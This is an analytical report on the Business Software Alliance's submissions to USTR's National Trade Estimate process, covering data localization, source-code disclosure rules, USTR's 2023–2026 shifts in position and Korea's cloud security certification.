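# BSA's National Trade Estimate filings on foreign AI and software rules

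## The filings and the report they feed

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) is a trade association of companies that sell software to businesses and governments. Each autumn it sends the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) a filing that lists foreign laws it regards as barriers to American software. USTR negotiates American trade agreements and investigates foreign trade practices. It draws on BSA's filing, and on comments from many other groups, for its National Trade Estimate (NTE) report, an annual country-by-country account of significant foreign trade barriers.

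BSA has long objected to data localization (rules requiring data to stay on servers inside a country) and to demands that companies disclose their source code. It also objects to Korea's certification requirement for cloud providers and, more recently, to foreign AI laws such as the European Union's AI Act. Governments usually say these measures protect privacy, security or safety. If USTR takes up a complaint, an industry's objection to another country's AI law can become an American negotiating demand. The complaint procedure is public and follows much the same calendar every year.

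### From the September call to the March report

Section 181 of the Trade Act of 1974 (19 USC 2241) requires USTR to publish the National Trade Estimate report every year. BSA (2022) quotes the statute's requirement that USTR "identify and analyze acts, policies, or practices" of foreign countries that form significant barriers to, or distortions of, American commerce. The law covers three kinds of commerce: exports of goods and services, including licensed intellectual property; direct investment abroad; and electronic commerce. A cloud service sold to a customer in Seoul can fall under more than one of these.

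The cycle begins in September with a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. The notice for the 2026 report, USTR's *Request for Comments on Significant Foreign Trade Barriers* (2025), appeared on 15 September 2025 and gave the public until 30 October to comment. The October deadline varies from year to year. USTR (2024) set it at the 17th, and the year before it was the 23rd, according to the American National Standards Institute's alert *Respond to USTR RFI on Significant Foreign Trade Barrier* (2023). USTR then prepares the report through the Trade Policy Staff Committee, an interagency body. USTR (2026) sent the latest report to the President and Congress on 31 March 2026. Each report is titled by its year of publication, so a filing from October 2025 belongs to the 2026 report.

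USTR sorts barriers into fourteen categories, including import policies, subsidies, labor and the environment. None of them refers to AI or source code by name, and a software company's complaints fall under several categories. Restrictions on cross-border data flows come under services, testing and certification under technical barriers to trade, closed bidding under government procurement, and technology transfer requirements under investment. For each barrier, USTR asks for the title of the law and a description of the problem, with particular emphasis on practices that may violate a trade agreement with the United States. It also invites updates on barriers covered in the previous report. The 2025 notice listed 68 export markets, counting the European Union and the Arab League as one each, and commenters could add others.

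USTR also asks commenters to estimate, "to the extent possible", how much American exports, investment or electronic commerce would grow if the foreign government removed the barrier, and to explain their method. This is the hardest request to meet. USTR wants the estimate given as one of four bands: below $25 million, $25 million to $100 million, $100 million to $500 million, or above $500 million. Such estimates would help officials rank complaints and give outsiders something to check.

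BSA's 2022 filing opens with the size of the software industry, which it said accounted for $1.9 trillion of American GDP and 15.8 million jobs in 2021 and spent more than $103 billion a year on research and development. Those figures are little help in estimating what any one foreign rule costs the industry. The filing then surveys digital barriers from data localization to procurement, but doesn't estimate the export gain from removing any of them. The closest it comes is in the part on intellectual property, where BSA put the commercial value of unlicensed software at $46 billion or more. That still isn't what USTR asked for, since many users of unlicensed software would switch to something cheaper, or go without, if they had to pay.

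USTR posts the comments online, except for passages that a commenter has certified as business secrets. It commits to considering them when it chooses which barriers to include, but the 2025 notice scheduled no hearing and promised no reply. USTR keeps whatever it leaves out of the report for possible use in later negotiations. This makes it harder to measure a commenter's influence from the published text, since an omitted complaint may still come up in trade talks and several commenters may have raised the same complaint.

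### What a listing does

An entry in the NTE report triggers no tariff or penalty and sets the foreign government no deadline. In its 2025 notice, USTR described the inventory as an aid to negotiations and a tool for enforcing American trade laws and agreements. To impose penalties, USTR can use Section 301 of the same Act, which lets it investigate a foreign practice and respond with tariffs or other measures. In November 2026, for example, USTR (2026) determined that practices of 14 economies relating to excess manufacturing capacity were unreasonable and burdened American commerce. It proposed action and published a separate report on each economy to support the determinations. An NTE entry does not rest on a formal finding of this kind.

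A third procedure, confusingly named "Special 301", is USTR's yearly review of intellectual property protection under section 182 of the Act. USTR's *Request for Comments and Notice of a Public Hearing* (2022) set out three grades for countries: Watch List, Priority Watch List and, worst, Priority Foreign Country. Special 301 has its own docket and its own report, due within 30 days of the NTE report, and unlike the 2025 NTE call it involves a hearing. At the hearing for the 2026 review, USTR said that the public filings had addressed more than 75 countries.

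| | NTE report | Special 301 review | Section 301 investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Significant trade barriers of all kinds | Intellectual property protection and enforcement | Particular practices of particular economies |
| Public comments | October | January | Case by case |
| Result | Inventory, around the end of March | Country watch lists, around the end of April | Determination, which can lead to tariffs or other measures |

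BSA uses all three. It made Special 301 submissions in January 2024 (BSA, 2024) and January 2026. In July 2026 it commented in a Section 301 investigation of Vietnam's intellectual property enforcement (BSA, 2026), but addressed only one of USTR's grounds, the lack of action against unlicensed software. BSA's NTE filing four years earlier had included a heading on unlicensed software.

Material also passes between the NTE and Section 301 procedures, in both directions. An NTE comment by the Consumer Technology Association (2025), which represents electronics companies, appears as Exhibit 8 in a Section 301 file concerning the online retailer Coupang. Balbontin and Nagrath (2026) argued in *Comments of ITIF*, an NTE comment from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, that the European Union's practices merit a Section 301 investigation. In *Comments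 Regarding Foreign Trade Barriers to U.S. Exports for 2027 Reporting* (2026), the Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP), a group that campaigns for strong patents, asked USTR to repeat in the next NTE report its earlier findings that several of Brazil's intellectual property practices were actionable under Section 301.

The report has probably carried more weight since 2025, when the Trump administration began to justify tariffs by pointing to foreign barriers. That March, USTR collected comments on "non-reciprocal" trade practices, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on Foreign Trade Barriers USTR* called the NTE report "the obvious starting point" for the exercise. In September, Cassidy Levy Kent's *Next Foreign Trade Barrier Report May Inform US Trade Negotiations* (2025) described the administration's "extensive reliance" on the previous report in shaping tariff policy.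 Cassidy Levy Kent is a law firm with trade clients and has reason to overstate the value of filing a comment, so its judgment deserves some discount. But USTR also connected the report to that policy when it released the 2026 edition, saying that commitments in its Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, the administration's new bilateral deals, were eliminating long-standing barriers.

Critics object to what USTR counts as a barrier. *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report*, by the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, called the report "a value judgment" and complained that for years it had covered more than policies that explicitly discriminate. The description is fair. Section 181 covers significant barriers whether or not they treat foreigners worse, and in its 2025 notice USTR invited complaints about "discriminatory or burdensome" barriers to data flows. BSA also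 uses a broad test. In 2022 it counted a data rule as a barrier if the rule restricted trade significantly more than its stated purpose required. A law that applies equally to domestic and foreign companies can meet that test. Much of the argument over foreign AI laws is about whether a trade barrier must involve unequal treatment or only unnecessary burden, because laws like the EU AI Act apply to European developers as well as American ones.

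### BSA and the Global Data Alliance

BSA's October 2022 filing listed 37 members. They included the large cloud providers Microsoft, IBM and Oracle; the data and AI company Databricks; and business software sellers such as Salesforce, Adobe and Workday. Some members were based outside the United States, including SAP in Germany, Trend Micro in Japan and Shopify in Canada. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed. The list dates from a month before ChatGPT's release, so it cannot be used to establish which AI developers are members in 2026.

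The members' commercial interest is fairly plain. When a government writes its own rules, a company that serves many countries from a few data centers has to pay for local servers, another audit or a separate version of its product. Governments are also large customers, so a procurement rule that excludes foreign clouds directly costs members sales. BSA acknowledged in 2022 that governments have a legitimate interest in secure software. But it wrote of data rules that governments justify on privacy or security grounds that "too often the real motivation appears to be protectionist". This is an advocate's interpretation, and officials in Jakarta or Brussels would describe their motives differently.

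AI also takes up a good deal of BSA's domestic work now. In December 2026 it urged American lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, as Dille reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026). BSA argued that companies across many industries benefit from them, partly through lower costs.

BSA's partner on data transfers is the Global Data Alliance, a coalition that files its own comments with USTR. BSA (2023) and the Alliance issued a joint statement in October 2023 attacking USTR's retreat from digital trade talks at the World Trade Organization. They signed separately, among fifteen signatories, a protest in April 2024 after USTR had cut many digital barriers from that year's report. The National Foreign Trade Council's *USTR’s Flawed Approach to Digital Trade in the 2024 National Trade Estimate*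 (2024) was the accompanying memorandum. BSA's 2022 filing cites an Alliance fact sheet for its claims that data transfers add trillions of dollars to world GDP and that three quarters of their value goes to industries such as agriculture and manufacturing. Because the two groups are so closely linked, an official who finds the same point in both filings does not have two independent sources for it.

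The NTE filing is also one of many papers that BSA sends to USTR. In March 2025, BSA (2025) answered the call for comments on non-reciprocal practices. BSA's *Comments on the Operation of the USMCA* (2025), on the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, followed in November, four days after the NTE deadline. In February 2026, BSA (2026) wrote to two senior USTR officials about Korea's cloud certification and said the letter built on its own submissions of March, July and October 2025 and the Alliance's of July and October. If USTR acts on a complaint it has received this often, people outside the agency can't easily attribute the action to the October filing in particular.

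### How the filings are built, and how they have changed

The number of country chapters grew from eight in 2020 to nine in 2021 and eleven in 2022. The 2022 chapters covered Australia, Brazil, China, the European Union, India, Indonesia, Japan, Korea, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Nine of the eleven are in Asia and the Pacific. BSA held up Singapore's copyright rules as a model in the same filing, so inclusion is not necessarily a sign of hostility.

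An executive summary before the chapters gives industry statistics, quotes the statute and groups the complaints by type, so that readers at USTR can see which countries share a problem before reading the detail on each country. In 2022 BSA named six types of digital barrier: data transfer and localization rules, discriminatory measures including digital taxes, customs requirements on electronic transmissions, security rules, national technical standards, and procurement restrictions. A second group covered intellectual property and included demands for source code review, which BSA classed under trade secrets.

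AI was in that second group too. The 2022 summary treated it mainly as a copyright question, much as the 2020 filing had. BSA explained that developers train AI systems on large amounts of data, and that copyright law determines whether they may copy protected works for this purpose. It praised Japan's 2018 copyright amendment and the EU's exceptions for text and data mining, stated that American law treats the necessary copying as fair use, and asked the US government to promote similar rules in countries such as Australia and Brazil. This part of the filing sought to spread permissive rules more than to fight restrictive ones. BSA was already working on AI regulation elsewhere. Its list of AI papers includes one on general-purpose AI in the EU AI Act, dated September 2022, a month before the filing.

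Since then BSA has taken many of its objections to AI laws directly to the governments writing them, with USTR as a second channel. The list includes comments on Korea's AI Basic Act in March 2025 and proposals for amending it that October, two weeks before the NTE deadline. It also includes submissions to Japan, India and Vietnam.

BSA also continued its annual filings. It submitted comments for the 2025 report on 17 October 2024 (BSA, 2024) and for the 2026 report on 30 October 2025 (BSA, 2025), each on the day of the deadline. The introduction to the filing for the 2025 report calls USTR's efforts "critical to supporting the global economic recovery amidst numerous global challenges", repeating a phrase from the 2022 cover letter, which referred to recovery from the pandemic. BSA's priorities have also lasted. When the 2025 report came out, BSA welcomed its sections on data transfer restrictions,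 data localization and other market access barriers, especially those affecting enterprise software.

BSA covers fewer markets than the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another technology trade group. CCIA counted 516 barriers in 61 countries in its 2025 filing. *CCIA Submits List of Digital Trade Barriers for USTR’s Annual Report* (Jones, 2026) puts the figures a year later at 778 barriers in 76 countries. CCIA presents the rise as evidence that barriers are multiplying, and some of it may be. But CCIA also looked at fifteen more countries and added three categories, including one for satellites and submarine cables, so the two totals are not directly comparable. On AI, CCIA singled out changes to foreign copyright laws that constrain model training in 2026, an emphasis close to BSA's in 2022.

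## Data localization and source-code demands

### BSA's case against data localization

BSA (2020) listed data localization first among the digital barriers it reported to USTR, and did so again two years later in almost the same words. BSA objects to outright orders to keep data in the country, conditions on sending data abroad that it considers unreasonable, and requirements to use domestic data centers, sometimes run by local vendors. In both years BSA named China, India, Korea, Indonesia and Vietnam as markets with such rules or proposals.

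BSA objects partly on commercial grounds, arguing that China's rules favor domestic businesses, which already have servers in the country, and prevent foreign ones from operating efficiently or at all. It also disputes the security reason that governments often give. BSA told USTR in 2022 that confining data to one country "does not improve security but instead ultimately hinders it". A provider that stores data in several distant places can recover it after physical damage to one site, and attackers have more trouble locating it. Security software that looks for unusual patterns in network traffic also works better when it can draw on traffic from many countries in real time.

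This argument is sound, but a large country can get much of the same redundancy from several data centers inside its borders. The argument also does not address the worry that a foreign government will obtain the data by legal order. The American CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand data from providers under US jurisdiction wherever the data is stored. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor and critic of American policy on the subject, argues in *The Global Battle for Data Control* that many localization measures respond to this law, and notes that USTR never mentions it in the 2026 NTE report.

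Local storage alone does little to address that worry, since the Act still applies to an American company's server in Toronto. Canada's federal IT agency has therefore proposed requiring government cloud data to stay in Canada under the control of providers that no foreign law can compel to give access without Canada's written consent. BSA's argument about redundancy has little bearing on such a rule, which excludes American companies because of the law they are subject to.

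BSA looks at how a rule is designed and how it operates to tell protectionism from genuine regulation. It asks whether the rule is more restrictive than necessary, whether it is a disguised restriction on transfers, and whether it treats cross-border transfers less favorably than domestic ones. Every localization rule fails the last test by definition, so failing it is not evidence of a protectionist motive. It is more useful to ask whether a less restrictive rule would have achieved the same goal.

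### Localization rules in four countries

India's rule on payment data gives BSA a good case on that point. On 6 April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, issued a directive without advance public consultation. It required payment companies to keep all their payment data "stored in a system only in India". A regulator that wants to inspect payment records needs access to a complete copy, but it can have that without forbidding a second copy abroad. India's government proposed this milder rule for sensitive data in its 2019 personal data bill, which would have required companies to keep a copy in India. BSA also objected that the directive defines data very broadly and would probably affect companies that merely supply services to payment processors.

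India withdrew the 2019 bill in August 2022, but the payment directive still applies. Geist lists the directive among the entries in the 2026 NTE report, along with 2025 instructions that impose localization on satellite communications providers. In July 2025, BSA (2025) was still urging Washington to get India to remove its localization rules. It also asked for software and cloud services to be exempt from "Make in India", a preference for local content in public procurement.

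Vietnam's Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2019, and Decree 53, which contains the detailed storage rule, has been in force since October 2022. The decree requires domestic enterprises to store data in Vietnam but does not address transfers abroad. A company can apparently comply by keeping a local copy, which makes the decree less restrictive than the Indian directive. BSA complained that the rule may indirectly prevent Vietnamese businesses from using foreign cloud services that have no storage in the country. BSA also could not tell from the text whether "domestic enterprises" included the local subsidiaries of foreign companies.

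The localization requirement was still in place in August 2025, when Vietnam drafted a revision of the law, and BSA (2025) asked the government to remove it. MLex's *BSA Urges Policymakers to Change Vietnam's Draft Cybersecurity Law* reports that BSA also objected to provisions allowing the government to access and delete data. It lists Amazon Web Services as a BSA member, which it was not in 2022. In Geist's summary of the 2026 NTE report, the Vietnam entry concerns a different measure, a wider definition of telecommunications that subjects cloud computing and data centers to notification, privacy and cybersecurity duties.

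China has built the most extensive controls of the three. In 2020 BSA's leading example was a draft regulation from 2017 on critical information infrastructure, the networks a government considers vital to security and public life. BSA said the draft, read with guidelines from 2020, would effectively require every cloud provider to store data in China. By 2022 BSA was objecting mainly to enacted laws. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 already required critical infrastructure operators, among others, to store personal and "important" data in China. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both in force since late 2021, extended controls to many other companies. BSA and 31 other associations had objected to the drafts, and BSA reported that China did not address their concerns.

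From September 2022 a company also had to pass a government security assessment before sending certain data abroad. This applied to "important data", the personal information of more than 100,000 people, and sensitive information on more than 10,000. BSA considered these thresholds very low, since 10,000 people are about 0.0007% of China's population. In March 2024 China raised the threshold for ordinary personal information to one million people. The underlying laws remain, and USTR listed them again in 2026, according to Geist. Foreign companies still have to work through a Chinese partner to provide cloud services in China.

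Governments sometimes relax localization rules. Indonesia adopted a localization regulation in 2012 and replaced it in October 2019 with one that kept public-sector data in the country but let private companies store theirs anywhere. BSA welcomed the change, arguing that how a company protects data matters more than where it stores it. Indonesia's financial regulators kept stricter rules, which were still in the NTE report in 2026.

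### Source code and the auditing of AI systems

Source code is often a valuable trade secret for a software company. BSA objects when governments require companies to disclose their code, or submit it for review, before they can sell or operate. In 2020 and 2022 it named China and Korea as countries that had adopted or proposed source code review. It also placed China, India and Indonesia in a broader category of countries that protect trade secrets weakly or demand that companies disclose sensitive information.

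In the clearest example, from the 2020 filing, China's encryption regulator required companies to hand over source code and other proprietary information for testing in state laboratories before they could sell certain encryption products. BSA also complained that China wanted to see "enterprise standards", the specifications of a company's own products. It said such disclosure put intellectual property at risk "with little security value". Korea demands source code when a company has its encryption certified, and BSA added in 2022 that many leading cloud providers would find the review impractical.

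BSA's complaint about China was shorter by then. It no longer mentioned the state laboratories or gave source code a separate heading, but it still warned against "unwarranted" disclosure under China's 2019 Cryptography Law, which implies that some disclosure may be justified. Other groups have continued to object in broader terms. The Telecommunications Industry Association's *2026 NTE and Section 1377 Comments* (2025) urged USTR to resist data localization, as well as source code mandates by "China and others".

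The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) reflects the industry's position by restricting both data localization and forced disclosure of source code. In November 2025, BSA called the agreement's digital chapter a "cornerstone" of American economic and national security strategy.

Critics of such clauses fear that they will block audits of AI systems. A regulator may need to examine how a hiring or lending system works to find out whether it discriminates, and the developer could cite the treaty to refuse. The risk is probably greatest for checks before sale, because the clauses are meant to stop governments from making disclosure a condition of entering the market. Governments increasingly want information at that stage, as the documentation duties in the EU AI Act show.

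BSA and other associations replied jointly in April 2024, in a memorandum that the National Foreign Trade Council published. The signatories argued that trade rules had never prevented Congress from passing new laws and that exceptions in trade agreements leave room to regulate AI. They cited the USMCA's source-code exception, which allows a regulator or court to make a company preserve and hand over its source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". The regulator or court must protect the code against unauthorized disclosure.

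That exception answers the simplest form of the objection. A regulator that suspects a lending system of discrimination can open an investigation and obtain the code. It is less clear whether a government could make every developer of such systems submit code for routine review, because the exception covers a "specific" inquiry. An agency could call each routine review a specific examination, but a developer could contest that. The exception covers regulators and courts but does not mention independent auditors or academics.

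Trade rules can make a law expensive to keep, so the claim that they have never stopped Congress is also weaker than it sounds. In 2015 Congress repealed the requirement for country-of-origin labels on beef and pork after the United States lost a case over it at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

Access to source code may not be the main issue for the largest AI models, because a language model's behavior depends heavily on its weights, the numerical values it acquires in training, and auditors can learn a good deal by testing the finished model. The USMCA exception does not mention weights, so it is unclear how far the agreement protects them.

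### USTR's change of position in 2023 and 2024

For years USTR sought much the same digital trade rules as the industry, but in October 2023 it withdrew its support for WTO proposals to protect cross-border data flows, prohibit localization and shield source code. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Association Letter on Digital Trade* (2024) describes this as the second retreat. USTR had already dropped these priorities in talks on the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a trade initiative with Asian and Pacific countries, and the letter attributes the collapse of those talks largely to that decision.

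USTR's reason was that the United States needed "policy space" for new laws on privacy and other matters before it negotiated on digital trade. Business and Congress reacted quickly. Ron Wyden, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, accused USTR of abandoning its leverage against China's digital expansion. In November a group of associations protested to the White House's national security and economic advisers in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to NSC and NEC on Digital Trade and WTO* (2023).

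USTR analyzed data localization in 24 countries in the 2023 NTE report and in seven in the 2024 edition, according to the joint memorandum of 12 April. The signatories found that USTR had dropped at least 80 digital measures from the report, including some that forced companies to disclose source code or algorithms. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) called the report "disappointing" but not surprising, since the move "had been telegraphed for weeks".

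USTR defended the cuts in the report itself. It wrote that earlier editions had grown beyond their statutory purpose, listing measures without regard to whether they might be "valid exercises of sovereign policy authority". In its view, the report should identify barriers that the US government "seeks to remove", which would exclude a foreign privacy law that the government did not want overturned.

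Consumer advocates have long wanted a narrower NTE report. Public Citizen, in its comments for the 2026 edition, described the report as "a proclamation to the world about what U.S. public policy priorities are". If so, listing a law that applies equally to every company puts the US government on record against that law, however good its purpose. The associations value this effect, and wrote in their memorandum that inclusion puts a country "on notice". They disagreed with USTR about whether the agency may leave out a barrier because it considers the foreign law legitimate.

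The associations based their answer on the text of section 181. The statute requires USTR to report significant barriers and to take certain factors into account, such as a measure's impact on American commerce and whether an international agreement covers it. The associations found no factor concerning whether the measure is a valid use of sovereign power. The statute also requires USTR to state what it has done about each listed barrier or give "the reasons for no action taken", so Congress evidently expected the report to contain barriers that the government had chosen to leave alone. The associations said USTR could record a foreign government's justification in the entry but had no mandate to rule on it.

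USTR's reading is hard to reconcile with the provision on inaction, and the associations have the stronger legal argument. They overstate the duty by calling the report a catalogue of "all foreign trade barriers", since the statute covers only significant ones. Deciding what is significant takes judgment, and USTR might have dropped many small entries on that ground, but the defense the associations quoted was based on sovereignty. The statutory text also does not resolve Public Citizen's complaint, which is about what the government ought to oppose. Congress could amend the section if it agreed with Public Citizen.

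The associations asked Congress to press USTR to reverse course, and suggested that Congress could reconsider the agency's funding and delegated authority on digital trade.

### The entries of 2025 and 2026

The entries began to return in the 2025 report, which USTR published after the Trump administration took office. Geist counts 12 country-level headings on data localization in it. If these match the country analyses that the associations counted, USTR had restored the total to half its 2023 level. The day after the release, BSA's *National Trade Estimate Highlights Digital Barriers* (2025) described the entries as opportunities for agreements to protect data transfers.

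References to cloud computing and data localization rose by roughly another 50 percent in the 2026 report, according to Geist. USTR added sections on Canada's cloud proposal, public procurement in Colombia and storage rules in Bolivia. It also used the term "sovereign cloud" for the first time. CCIA (2026) also highlighted localization mandates and restrictions on cloud services among the barriers in the report.

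Geist's full list for 2026 names more than 30 countries, but that figure is not comparable with the previous year's 12 headings. His list includes Saudi Arabia, for a power to make cloud providers install filtering software, and Japan, for a ¥72.5 billion subsidy program that largely excludes foreign companies. As he describes them, neither measure requires anyone to keep data in the country. The recovery since 2024 is clear enough, but its size depends on what one counts.

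Geist mainly criticizes USTR for not distinguishing legitimate security measures from protectionism. The same report lists both Canada's proposal, which came out of a transparent procurement process, and Turkey's ban on public institutions using cloud computing. The 2024 dispute was over the opposite practice, when USTR left out measures that might be legitimate. By 2026 it was listing them with little regard to their purpose.

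Geist's list includes El Salvador, which used to require on-site storage of credit history data but changed its rules in 2025 to permit cloud storage after American trade negotiators raised the matter. He expects Washington to try the same approach elsewhere. No other case on his list connects American pressure as directly to the repeal of a localization rule, but El Salvador had no chapter in BSA's 2020 or 2022 filing.

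USTR changed its treatment of data localization twice between 2023 and 2026, while BSA's argument against localization stayed nearly constant, so BSA's filings cannot explain either change. USTR cut the entries after a policy change inside the agency and restored entries under a new administration. BSA kept filing after the cuts, but no entries returned until the edition after the April 2024 protest.

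BSA may still have affected which entries returned, since officials need current details of foreign laws and commenters supply them. But USTR was hearing the same thing from others, including the Consumer Technology Association, which repeated the memorandum's figures in its comments for the 2025 report. BSA's complaints also match USTR's entries only loosely. BSA criticized localization requirements in Brazil's guidelines for government cloud purchases in both 2020 and 2022, yet Brazil is missing from Geist's list for 2026. The list does include Bolivia, Colombia and Serbia, although BSA had given none of them a chapter. Brazil's omission is only weak evidence that USTR passed over BSA's advice, because Brazil may have changed its guidelines since 2022 or BSA may have stopped complaining about them.

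## Korea's cloud security certification

A company needs a certificate under the Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP) to sell cloud services to a Korean ministry, city government or public university. BSA has complained about the program since at least 2020, when it told USTR that certification had "proven impossible" for foreign providers. USTR has listed CSAP as a barrier under presidents of both parties, and American trade associations raised the complaint again during the 2025 tariff talks.

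### How the certification works

The Korea Internet and Security Agency created CSAP in 2016 as administrative guidance. In March 2022, a revision of the Cloud Computing Promotion Act made it a legal requirement for central, provincial and local government bodies, with very few exceptions. Korea began reviewing the program that August and said it would use FedRAMP, the US government's cloud security program, as a benchmark. In January 2023, it sorted public-sector systems into Low, Medium and High tiers by risk.

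In a February 2026 letter to USTR, *Updated Concerns Regarding Korea’s Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP)*, BSA objected to four of CSAP's requirements. The 2023 reform had already lifted one of those requirements for the Low tier.

| Requirement | What a provider must do | Still applies to the Low tier? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical network separation | Run public bodies on machines and networks that no other customer uses | No |
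| Korean encryption | Use the Korean algorithms ARIA or SEED | Yes |
| Data in Korea | Keep all public-sector data in the country | Yes |
| Staff in Korea | Base operations and management personnel in the country | Yes |

Cloud providers normally run many customers on the same machines and keep them apart with software, which is called logical separation. Physical separation requires a provider to build a second, smaller cloud for Korean public bodies, which loses much of the economy of scale that makes cloud computing cheap. The encryption rule also forces providers to build something specially for Korea. ARIA and SEED conform to international standards, but few organizations outside Korea use them, and most use the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The National Intelligence Service (NIS), which certifies encryption for government use in Korea, indicated in September 2024 that it would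 relax this rule up to the Medium tier. According to BSA, Korea had not amended CSAP to match by February 2026.

Three US providers held certificates by then, all for the Low tier. That gives them access to only a small part of the market, because the Low tier covers only open, public systems that contain no personal information. Korea's Personal Information Protection Act defines personal information broadly, and BSA says even a minimal amount moves a system up to Medium or High. Jungwon Yoon of *Asia Economy* gives reservation systems as an example of the Medium tier. A provider with a Low certificate could presumably host a museum's opening hours but not its ticket bookings. BSA says most public systems are in the upper two tiers, but gives no figure.

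### Korea's security reasons and BSA's answer

BSA traced the separation rule to security concerns at the NIS. On shared machines, an attacker who breaks into one customer's systems might reach another's, and separate machines remove that route. Officials can also inspect a data center if it is in Korea. According to Korean press reports that BSA cited in February, providers without a data center in Korea would struggle to win sensitive projects because of concerns about inspections and control.

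In the newspaper column *The United States Sets Its Sights on Korea’s AI Infrastructure*, Kim (2026) defended CSAP and physical separation as minimum safeguards for public data and pointed out that Washington restricts TikTok on national security grounds. At a National Assembly forum in November 2022, experts warned that the planned tiers would put domestic companies at a disadvantage and expose sensitive data to foreign operators, as Lee reported in *Cloud Security Certification Relaxation Benefits Only Overseas Operators*.

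BSA accepts that a few countries require physical separation for defense and other highly sensitive work. It objects that Korea applies the rule across most of the public sector, including universities and systems that hold no sensitive data. It considers logical separation secure enough for these, and says other governments accept AES encryption for their most sensitive uses. It also repeats its point about backups abroad.

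This is a good answer for a university timetable, and Korea partly conceded the point when it created the Low tier. It is a less complete answer for personal records. BSA wants Korea to lift all four requirements for the Medium tier and remove references to personal information from CSAP. It would keep the High tier's requirements but does not say which personal records belong there. The European Chamber of Commerce in Korea made a more specific proposal, according to MLex's *South Korea urged to ease cloud security rules* (2025). It would reserve the High tier for the most sensitive agencies, such as those handling defense, security and sensitive health data, and put the others in lower tiers.

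### BSA's text beside USTR's

USTR raised the main complaint in its *2019 National Trade Estimate Report on Foreign Trade Barriers*, before either of the two BSA filings discussed here. It objected to Korean guidelines that required physical separation and government-recognized encryption for public-sector clouds. The guidelines carried no penalty, but USTR wrote that institutions usually followed them and that they applied to more than 10,000 institutions, including public hospitals and government-owned banks.

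BSA's 2020 and 2022 filings covered the same two requirements and the storage of data in Korea. They also objected to the source code review in Korea's encryption certification. Neither filing mentioned the staffing rule, which appears in USTR's *2023 National Trade Estimate Report on Foreign Trade Barriers*. BSA wrote in October 2022 that a bill to make CSAP binding had been "recently proposed", although USTR says CSAP became legally binding that March. USTR must therefore have had other sources for its entry.

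In 2023 USTR described CSAP as "elevated from administrative guidance to a legal requirement". BSA used exactly those words in its letter three years later, so either it took them from USTR or both took them from the same source.

A neighboring passage in the 2023 report, on Korea's separate security tests for network equipment, may show the opposite. BSA had reported in October 2022 that the NIS now let less sensitive institutions buy internationally certified products "without additional domestic security verification", while central administrative bodies and metropolitan governments still had to buy domestically certified ones. Five months later, USTR made the same point with the same phrase and nearly the same list of institutions. It added that the institutions still subject to the tests made up over 90 percent of the public-sector market. USTR may have worked from BSA's filing, or both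 may have used a third text.

USTR's *2024 National Trade Estimate Report on Foreign Trade Barriers* acknowledged the new tiers and said a provider needed at least the Medium tier to participate effectively in the government's digital transformation. But its wording could suggest that the Low tier still required physical separation, which BSA's letter contradicts. USTR repeated its complaint about the Medium tier in 2025, according to Asia Economy.

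The Korea chapter grew from seven pages to ten in 2026, according to Asia Economy's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026). The last column below is based on that article and Asia Economy's *U.S. Points to Platform Law as Korea's Trade Barrier* (2026). A dash means the complaint does not appear in the passages on cloud services or in those articles.

| Complaint | BSA, 2020 and 2022 | USTR, 2023 and 2024 | BSA, February 2026 | USTR, 2026 |
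|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical separation | Yes | Yes | Yes, above the Low tier | Yes, as a fear about a new NIS framework |
| Korean encryption | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for network equipment |
| Data in Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff in Korea | — | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source code review | Yes | — | — | — |
| Medium tier needed | — | 2024 only | Yes | Yes |
| Personal information excluded from the Low tier | — | — | Yes | — |
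| AI computing tender closed to foreign companies | — | — | — | Yes |

BSA and USTR agree on the basic requirements but differ on newer points. BSA's most practical request in 2026 concerned the personal information rule, because that rule keeps certified American providers out of most of the market. Asia Economy's accounts of USTR's text do not mention it. They give more space to a May 2025 tender for AI chips and cloud services, which Korea's science ministry limited to Korean companies. BSA's letter, sent a month before USTR's report came out, did not mention the tender.

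The tender is also a simpler case of discrimination than CSAP, because it excluded foreign companies by nationality. CSAP sets the same requirements for everyone, and Korean providers find them easier to meet. Asia Economy's *What the US Overlooks While Criticizing Korea’s Digital Barriers* (2026) reports that a science ministry official attributed the tender's restriction to special circumstances.

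### The trade talks of 2025 and 2026

USTR raised CSAP with Korea twice in 2022 and twice in 2023, and urged it to align the certification with internationally accepted standards. USTR had no strong treaty clause to rely on. The US-Korea free trade agreement covers digital barriers less fully than newer US agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-South Korea Bilateral Trade Relations*. The Trump administration's tariffs gave the United States more leverage.

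BSA tried to get CSAP onto the agenda for USTR's trade talks. In March 2025, BSA asked USTR to prioritize a list of digital barriers in its ongoing talks with trading partners. On 7 July, BSA followed up with a submission on CSAP alone. It cited USTR's own 2025 report, which had identified the program as a barrier, as a reason to act.

Korea's trade ministry counted 21 barriers in the 2025 report and planned to address them through the free trade agreement's consultative bodies, according to Asia Economy's *US USTR Points Out 21 Korean Non-Tariff Barriers* (2025). In August, six associations, including CCIA, complained to the US Commerce Secretary that Korea had made no clear commitment to remove digital barriers, including CSAP, according to Asia Economy's *Six Organizations Including CCIA Send Letter to US Secretary of Commerce*.

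That November, President Lee Jae Myung and President Trump issued a joint fact sheet after a summit, in which Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States and pledged not to discriminate against American companies in its digital laws and policies. USTR described the pledge to Congress in March 2026. Asia Economy's *USTR* (2026) quotes the examples USTR gave, which included network usage fees and online competition rules but not cloud certification.

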